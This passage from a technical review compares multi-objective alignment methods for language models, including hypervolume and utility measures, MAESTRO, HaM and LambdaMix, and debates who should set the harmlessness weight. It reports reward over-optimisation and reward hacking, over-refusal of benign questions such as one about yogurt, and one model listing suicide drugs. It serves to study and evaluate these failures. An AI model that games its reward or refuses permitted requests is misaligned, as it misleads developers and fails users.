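where the maximum is over the policies the network can represent. Under this assumption, $\theta^*$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible solution to the max-min problem. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, its policy is also Pareto optimal among the representable policies whenever all the weights are positive.

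The guarantee follows almost entirely from the assumption that one network can be close to optimal for every weight vector. Such a network is also close to optimal on average under any fixed distribution of weights, so the guarantee gives no reason to prefer an adversary. An adversary is most useful when one network can't serve all the weights well, but the assumption rules that out. The guarantee also doesn't show that training will find $\theta^*$. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the rank-based update is a heuristic and does not follow the exact gradient of the max-min objective.

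Even a small $\varepsilon$ can allow a large loss on an objective with a low weight, because a policy that dominates the trained one can be better on objective $i$ by as much as $\varepsilon/w_i$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $w_i = 0.1$, the loss can be as large as half a point. The KL penalty also adds to $\varepsilon$, because it keeps even a perfectly trained model from reaching the highest rewards.

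### Newer and larger models

*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) compares several of these approaches on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.6-27B and Olmo 3 7B. Its method, LambdaMix, trains one low-rank adapter per objective and adds the adapters to the base model in proportion to the objectives' weights. It normalises each reward separately, as in GDPO, then combines the rewards using the same weights. Training starts with equal weights and gradually widens their range, which is another way to avoid committing to one distribution of weights.

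They retrained MOC, Panacea and prompt conditioning with GRPO to make them more comparable with LambdaMix. LambdaMix had the largest hypervolume for helpfulness and harmlessness on all three Qwen models. On Qwen3.5-9B it reached 0.87, compared with 0.78 for prompt conditioning, the best baseline. On that model and the 27-billion-parameter one, some setting of LambdaMix dominated every baseline result. On Olmo 3, a method that routes prompts among separately trained adapters had a larger hypervolume than LambdaMix.

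The methods differed most in how much the weights changed the model's behaviour. On Qwen3.5-9B, changing the weights shifted LambdaMix's average helpfulness by up to 1.93 points, but the prompt-conditioned model's by only 0.30. The gap was smaller on Qwen3-4B, where the shift was 0.79 for LambdaMix and 0.58 for MOC, which also has the weights in its prompt. These results favour putting the weights in the parameters, whereas Lee and colleagues found that a prompt was enough to beat Panacea. Karouzos and Aletras did not test MAESTRO, so the prompt-conditioned model's narrow range could come from the prompt itself or from the weights used in training.

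As in the MAESTRO tests, the shared model beat models trained for a single weighting. With equal weights on Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness, while a dedicated GDPO model scored 5.04 and 7.75. The dedicated model could in principle have learned a policy at least as good, so part of LambdaMix's lead probably comes from how well each method trained within its budget.

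## Measuring a frontier and choosing a point

Researchers have compared most of these training methods by hypervolume, but they don't always need a number. Frontier F is clearly better than frontier G if, for every point on G, some point on F dominates it, because anyone who prefers more reward to less can then ignore G. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) judge their results by this test in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*. But frontiers often cross, and then the ranking depends on the measure.

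### Hypervolume and its reference point

Suppose a method produces three models with reward vectors (0.9, 0.2), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.9). Measured from the reference point (0, 0), each model dominates a rectangle that stretches from that point to its reward vector. The rectangles overlap, so the easiest way to find the total area is to cut it into vertical strips:

$$0.2\times0.9 + 0.4\times0.6 + 0.3\times0.2 = 0.48.$$

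Without the middle model, the area is $0.2\times0.9 + 0.7\times0.2 = 0.32$. Measured from (−1, −1), the hypervolume is 3.28 with the middle model and 3.12 without it. The middle model adds 0.16 in both cases, which is a 50% gain from the nearer reference point but only 5% from the farther one.

Changing the reference point can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the developer can keep only two of the models. Measured from (0, 0), the middle model and one end model have a hypervolume of 0.42, compared with 0.32 for the two end models. Measured from (−1, −1), the two end models have the larger hypervolume, 3.12 compared with 2.92, because moving the reference point farther away makes the rectangles at the ends much larger.

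Lee and colleagues set the reference point slightly below the worst score that any compared method reached on each objective. This is reasonable, but adding one bad method to the comparison can change every other method's hypervolume. For the same reason, hypervolumes from different papers are generally not comparable.

Hayes and colleagues object that hypervolume does not correspond to anything a user wants. Adding a model at the far end of the frontier can raise it a lot even if nobody would use that model, while adding a valuable model close to existing ones barely changes it. Hypervolume can also rise when the added model is one that some users would never choose. With only the full explanation at (1, 0) and the refusal at (0, 1), the hypervolume from (0, 0) is zero. Adding the guarded answer at (0.4, 0.4) raises it to 0.16, although no user who ranks answers by a weighted sum would choose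 that answer.

### What a user would gain

Hayes and colleagues recommend measuring the benefit to users directly. Expected utility is the value each user gets from the best policy in the set for them, averaged over the users a developer expects. If each user values a policy by a weighted sum of its rewards, and every weight is equally likely, the three models have an expected utility of 0.729, compared with 0.725 without the middle model. The middle model therefore raises expected utility by about 0.5% for these users, although it raised hypervolume by 50%.

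The maximal utility loss is the most that any user loses because the set is incomplete. If the middle model is missing, a user who weights the two rewards equally gets 0.55 instead of 0.60, and this loss of 0.05 is the largest for any user whose utility is a weighted sum. A user who cares only about the lower of the two rewards gets 0.2 instead of 0.6. How much the middle model matters therefore depends on how users value the rewards, which hypervolume doesn't account for.

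A developer who knows little about the users can use the additive $\varepsilon$-measure. It is the smallest $\varepsilon$ such that, for every point on the true frontier, some model in the set is at most $\varepsilon$ worse on each objective. If the three models make up the true frontier, dropping the middle one gives $\varepsilon = 0.4$. No user who judges models by a weighted sum of the rewards, or by the lower reward, can then lose more than 0.4. Hayes and colleagues consider this measure more useful than hypervolume, but it requires the true frontier, which is unknown for a language model, so researchers have to substitute the best results from all the methods they tested.

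Another measure, sparsity, averages the squared gaps between neighbouring points, and lower is better. It is 0.25 for the three models and 0.98 without the middle one. But three almost identical models would score close to zero, so a low value is a good sign only if the models also cover a wide range of trade-offs.

In a simulation of a dam, where the goals were to limit flooding and to supply water, Hayes and colleagues found one training step that almost doubled expected utility but raised hypervolume by only 30%. The exact percentages depend on the zero point of the rewards and on the reference point, but the step was clearly a larger improvement in expected utility than in hypervolume.

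### Following the weights

All these measures let the user pick the best policy from a set. A model that takes weights as input has to pick for the user, and it can have an excellent frontier while responding to the weights in the wrong way. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate the weighted reward that the model earns at each weight vector when given those same weights,

$$s_{\mathbf{w}} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid\cdot,\mathbf{w})\big).$$

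Their inner-product measure is the average of $s_{\mathbf{w}}$ over a grid of weights. They also report the minimum of $s_{\mathbf{w}}$ over the grid and the preference gap, which is the maximum minus the minimum.

The table applies these measures to three imaginary models, using weights of 1, 0.5 and 0 on the first objective. The first model earns the matching reward vector from the example at each weight. The second has the same three behaviours but swaps the two objectives' weights, and the third always earns (0.6, 0.6).

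| Model | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Inner product | Worst-served weight | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the weights | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Reads them backwards | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Ignores them | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The model that follows the weights gets the same hypervolume as the model that applies them in reverse, and the same score on its worst-served weight as the model that ignores them. The preference gap is smallest, and so apparently best, for the model that ignores the weights. Lee and colleagues warn about this and advise against using the gap on its own.

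The inner product ranks the three models sensibly, but it can be high even when the frontier is short. On the summarisation task, Panacea had the highest inner product of the five methods, 0.670, and the lowest hypervolume, 0.790. The inner product also depends on the rewards' scales. If one reward ranges ten times as widely as the other, the average mostly reflects that reward. But multiplying a reward by ten multiplies every hypervolume by ten and leaves the ranking unchanged, as long as the reference point is scaled in the same way.

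### Training for hypervolume

Mukherjee and colleagues use hypervolume as the training target. Their method, HaM, trains several policies together and asks nobody for weights, because it is meant for developers who don't know them. For each policy and each objective it computes

$$\mathcal{L}_j(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_j(x,y)\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where the prompts and responses come from a fixed dataset and the rewards lie between 0 and 1. This number is higher when the policy gives high probability to the responses that score well on objective $j$. HaM rescales the numbers to lie between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the policies to increase the hypervolume of the resulting points.

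For two policies, the hypervolume is the sum of the areas of two rectangles minus the area of their overlap. The general formula has one term for every non-empty group of policies, which means 31 terms for five policies and more than a million for twenty. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a random estimate that takes less computation, but they did not need it because they trained five policies by default. The five policies share one network and differ only in the last layer, so they take little more memory than a single model.

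HaM has no explicit weights, but the reference point has much the same effect. Suppose one score of the model at (0.9, 0.2) rises by a small $\delta$. Measured from (0, 0), the hypervolume grows by $0.2\delta$ if the first score rises and by $0.3\delta$ if the second does, so training moves the model towards the middle. Measured from (−1, −1), the gains are $1.2\delta$ and $0.3\delta$, so training moves it away from the middle. A tunable constant in HaM's rescaling step determines where zero lies, so changing it also changes which trade-offs the policies settle on. A policy that another one strictly dominates adds no hypervolume, and small changes to its scores leave the hypervolume unchanged.

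The quantity inside the hypervolume is also not the expected reward. A policy that maximised $\mathcal{L}_j$ exactly would give each response a probability proportional to its frequency in the dataset times its reward. This would multiply the probability ratio between a response with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5 by only two, whereas reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength 0.1 would multiply it by about 150. HaM's policies therefore stay fairly close to the data.

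Mukherjee and colleagues compared HaM with RiC and with training on five fixed weightings, using OPT models with 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters. For harmlessness and helpfulness, HaM dominated both alternatives on the smaller model but only the fixed weightings on the larger one. When they trained the smaller model further on its own responses, no method dominated another. For harmlessness and humour, HaM dominated both alternatives in all three settings.

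These frontiers are hard to interpret, however. Mukherjee and colleagues sorted 200 test prompts into clusters and plotted one point for each combination of policy and cluster. A single policy can therefore produce several points on the frontier because some prompts are easier than others. Part of the plotted frontier then reflects differences in prompt difficulty rather than trade-offs a user can make by choosing a policy.

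### Noise and budgets

Lee and colleagues report means and standard deviations over five runs with different random seeds. On summaries, MAESTRO's hypervolume was 1.478 with a standard deviation of 0.111, and Bone Soups' was 1.470 with a standard deviation of 0.026. The difference of 0.008 is about a sixth of its standard error, so it is no evidence that either method is better. For harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, MAESTRO led 10.59 to 9.48, a difference of about ten standard errors.

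Error bars are especially important for frontiers, because models that score well by chance tend to look undominated. If a developer scores eleven identical models on 500 responses each, with a standard deviation of 1 across individual scores, the highest average on each objective will be about 0.07 too high and the models will appear to form a short frontier. The developer can avoid this by using one set of prompts to find the undominated models and another to score them. Hayes and colleagues likewise recommend a separate, thorough evaluation before a user chooses a policy, because otherwise the user may overlook the best policy and be disappointed by the one selected.

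Methods can be compared at equal compute per run or at equal total compute. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, MORLHF and MAESTRO had similar compute budgets per run, but MORLHF used about eleven times as much compute in total. The budget per run matters to a developer who needs a single weighting. For a developer who needs all eleven weightings, the total matters, and the most informative comparison would show each method's hypervolume at several total budgets.

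Tuning is part of the budget too, because a method can easily look bad when someone else chooses its settings. Lee and colleagues trained MAESTRO and Bone Soups at three learning rates, and MAESTRO had the better frontier at each. They also found that Bone Soups' frontier collapsed when each specialist gave its main reward a weight of 0.6, although the original paper had suggested that value.

### Frontiers of reward models

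All these measures assume that the reward models' scores are correct. To study what happens when they aren't, researchers usually let a more reliable reward model, called the gold model, stand in for people. In the set-up of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a gold model with seven billion parameters labels the comparisons, and much smaller reward models learn from those labels. The researchers then train a language model on a small reward model and track the gold score as the language model moves away from its starting point. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the typical result, called over-optimisation, from an experiment by Gao and colleagues. The score used in training keeps rising, while the gold score rises at first and then falls. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*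 (2025), a textbook, gives the example of long, confident answers that score well but don't help the reader.

A model trained on several rewards can over-optimise one and neglect the others. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports translation models that learned to write readable text regardless of whether it matched the original. GRPO had given readability more weight because that reward varied more, and rescaling each reward separately reduced the problem.

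The most detailed recent evidence concerns images rather than text. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with four reward models. They checked how often each reward model agreed with people about which of two images was better. CLIP, which scores how well an image matches its description, agreed 60% of the time, and the best of the four 88%. After 400 steps of training on CLIP alone, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, while the scores from two models of human preference had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%.

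Averages can hide this kind of damage, so Ba and colleagues also count how many images improve on all four rewards and how many worsen on all four. When they trained on an equally weighted sum of the rewards, 12.7% of images scored higher than the original model's on every reward and 3.2% scored lower on every reward. If training had no effect and the four scores were independent, both figures would be 6.25%. The same counts would be useful for language models.

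Ba and colleagues' method builds a separate frontier for each prompt from 50 sampled images and trains the model to move dominated images towards it. It also stops using a reward model when a GPT-4o judge detects that the images are getting worse. The method raised the share of images that improved on every measure to 17.1%. Dropping unreliable reward models seems to matter a great deal, since adding the judge to precomputed frontiers raised the share from 7.4% to 14.9%. Ba and colleagues attribute reward hacking partly to using one target score for all prompts, but the target in the loss function they criticise is a constant, so it has no effect on the gradient.

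Ten people then compared images from this method with images from other models. They preferred this method's images to the original model's 76% of the time, and to those of a model trained on a weighted sum 80% of the time. This suggests that people liked the weighted-sum model's images no better than the original's, though nobody compared those two models side by side. Yet the weighted-sum model dominates the original by the usual definition, because it had higher averages on all four training rewards when tested on a different set of prompts.

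### Re-scoring with unseen reward models

Scoring the same responses with reward models that were not used in training is a cheaper check than a human study. Lee and colleagues did this for harmlessness and helpfulness. MAESTRO still had the outermost frontier on both HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, but RiC's frontier fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning. RiC probably depends more on the quirks of its training reward models because it learns to produce responses that those models would give particular scores.

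On HH-RLHF, every method also produced models that refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" when most of the weight was on harmlessness. The harmlessness model used in training scored these refusals highly, but the unseen one gave them low scores. Under the unseen models, the cautious half of every frontier got worse on both objectives, so many trade-offs that had looked Pareto optimal were not. BeaverTails did not have this problem because its prompts are harmful and refusing is usually right.

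The unseen reward models are only a partial check because they may share errors with the ones used in training, such as scoring long answers too highly. It also helps to examine which features of an answer raise each reward model's score. The humour score in these experiments comes from a classifier that gives higher scores to brief, casual replies than to long explanations, so the frontier between humour and helpfulness may partly reflect a trade-off between short and long answers.

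### When the rewards barely conflict

A short frontier may also mean that there is little trade-off between the rewards. Lee and colleagues measured how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses the same way, using a model trained on neither reward. Chance alone would give 50% agreement.

| Objectives | Same order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless and helpful, BeaverTails | 26.1% | −0.66 |
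| Humorous and helpful, BeaverTails | 35.6% | −0.43 |
| Summary quality and faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.19 |

The correlation between two rewards indicates roughly how much raising one changes the other. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, training on one reward with a KL penalty raises it by $1/\beta$ and changes the other by $\rho/\beta$. Each point gained in helpfulness would then lower harmlessness by about two thirds of a point, while each point gained in summary quality would lower faithfulness by only about a fifth of a point.

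When Lee and colleagues replaced the reward model for summary quality with a different one, MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses at every weighting. Even MORLHF, which trains a separate model for each weighting, produced results that varied only slightly. A developer who measures the correlation between the rewards before training can tell whether a method that covers the whole frontier is worth using.

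### Pareto optimality does not choose

Even a perfectly measured frontier doesn't determine which policy to use. A model that refuses every request can be on the frontier, because no other model is more harmless. But if refusing and answering the yogurt question get the same harmlessness score, a model that answers it and refuses everything else dominates the one that always refuses, because it is more helpful. If the reward model scores the refusal higher, the model that always refuses can stay on the frontier. Anyone choosing a point near that end should first check that the higher score reflects less harm.

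Showing how each option does on each objective helps people judge the options. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that breaks a vase. With a single combined reward, the only explanation its owner can get is that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. With separate objectives, the owner learns that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then decide whether the robot misjudged the risk or had the wrong priorities.

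### Who sets the weights

In most training pipelines, the developer sets the weights. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the example of Kimi k1.5, whose developers added a length reward with an explicit weight. Fixing the weights lets the developer test the one resulting model thoroughly, whereas a model that accepts any weights needs testing across the whole simplex. The drawback, which Hayes and colleagues raise, is that engineers end up deciding for other people.

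Users can set the weights themselves if the model accepts them. A MAESTRO prompt, for example, begins "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." But most people don't know what 80% will do, and its effect depends on the rewards' scales. Mukherjee and colleagues prefer to show people several finished policies and let them choose. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) instead predicts the weights from the prompt, so whoever trains the predictor makes the decision for the user.

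A developer can also infer weights from people's choices. Liu, Kong and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration (Student Abstract)*, use a large language model to write several simple reward functions for a robot task, then fit the weights of their sum to human comparisons. After each fit, they update the robot's policy with an extra term that keeps it moving along the frontier. On two Meta-World tasks, the robot succeeded almost as often as one trained on an expert's reward, and on one ManiSkill2 task it did better. The results are brief and cover only robot manipulation with five seeds, so they don't show that the approach works for chatbots.

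Under the Bradley–Terry model, the weights can be estimated from how often people prefer one response to another. Suppose one response is 2 points more helpful than another and 1 point less harmless, and 73% of people prefer it. Its weighted score must then be 1 point higher. If $w$ is the weight on helpfulness and $1-w$ is the weight on harmlessness, then $2w - (1-w) = 1$, so $w = 2/3$. If 95% preferred it, the gap would have to be 3, but it can't exceed 2 when the weights sum to one. The fit therefore also needs a scale factor for how decisive people are.

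Fitted weights still reflect the developer's judgements. *REMOR* (2025) trained a language model to write peer reviews, using weights fitted to people's choices between reviews. Some weights came out negative, meaning that people seemed to prefer reviews with less of a supposedly good quality. The researchers considered this unreasonable, so they forced the weights to be positive. They also adjusted them so that no quality would drop out. These changes may well have been sensible, but they made the final weights depend on the researchers' judgement as well as the data.

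The result also depends on whose comparisons go into the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooled comparisons don't reveal a neutral human preference, because the sampling and the fitting procedure determine how different people's views are combined. Suppose 60% of annotators put a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and the rest put 0.2 on it. In each pair they compare, one response is one point better on helpfulness and one point worse on the other objective. The fitted weight is 0.56, which matches neither group's. If members of the larger group each label twice as many pairs, with everyone's preferences unchanged, the fitted weight rises to 0.65.

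### Setting harmlessness to zero

The hardest case is a user who wants no weight on harmlessness at all. MAESTRO accepts any weights, and Lee and colleagues tested this setting. The main premise for allowing it comes from Hayes and colleagues, who argue that the people affected by a trade-off should make it. They write about decisions such as running a reservoir, but the argument also applies to a chatbot user who is tired of being refused. When the harmlessness model gives high scores to refusing a question about yogurt, the user's only remedy is to lower that model's weight. The results can be innocuous, as when MAESTRO listed animals to hunt instead of refusing.

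However, the same premise is a reason not to let the user decide alone. In the reservoir example, the people who live on the shore have a stake in the water level. Similarly, if a chatbot gives advice on arson, the victims of the fire have a stake in its answer. The user may also be the one at risk. When Mukherjee and colleagues asked their models about drugs for suicide, a policy that favoured helpfulness listed several, while another declined to give medical advice. It would be wrong to treat a question like that as a considered choice of weights.

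Setting the weight on harmlessness to zero also raises a technical problem. Maximizing a weighted sum of rewards is guaranteed to give a Pareto-optimal policy only if every weight is positive or the best policy is unique. With a zero weight, training does not favor the less harmful of two equally helpful policies, so a user who only wanted fewer refusals could get a model that is more harmful without being any more helpful.

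Requiring a minimum weight solves this technical problem but not the others. In the earlier example, the model fully answers the dangerous question once the weight on helpfulness passes 2/3, so the minimum weight on harmlessness would have to be at least 1/3, and higher if the dangerous answer were more useful. Requiring a minimum level of harmlessness in each response to a dangerous prompt is more reliable, provided that the developer can recognise those prompts. Users could then choose how cautious the model should be about hunting, but they could not make it help with arson.
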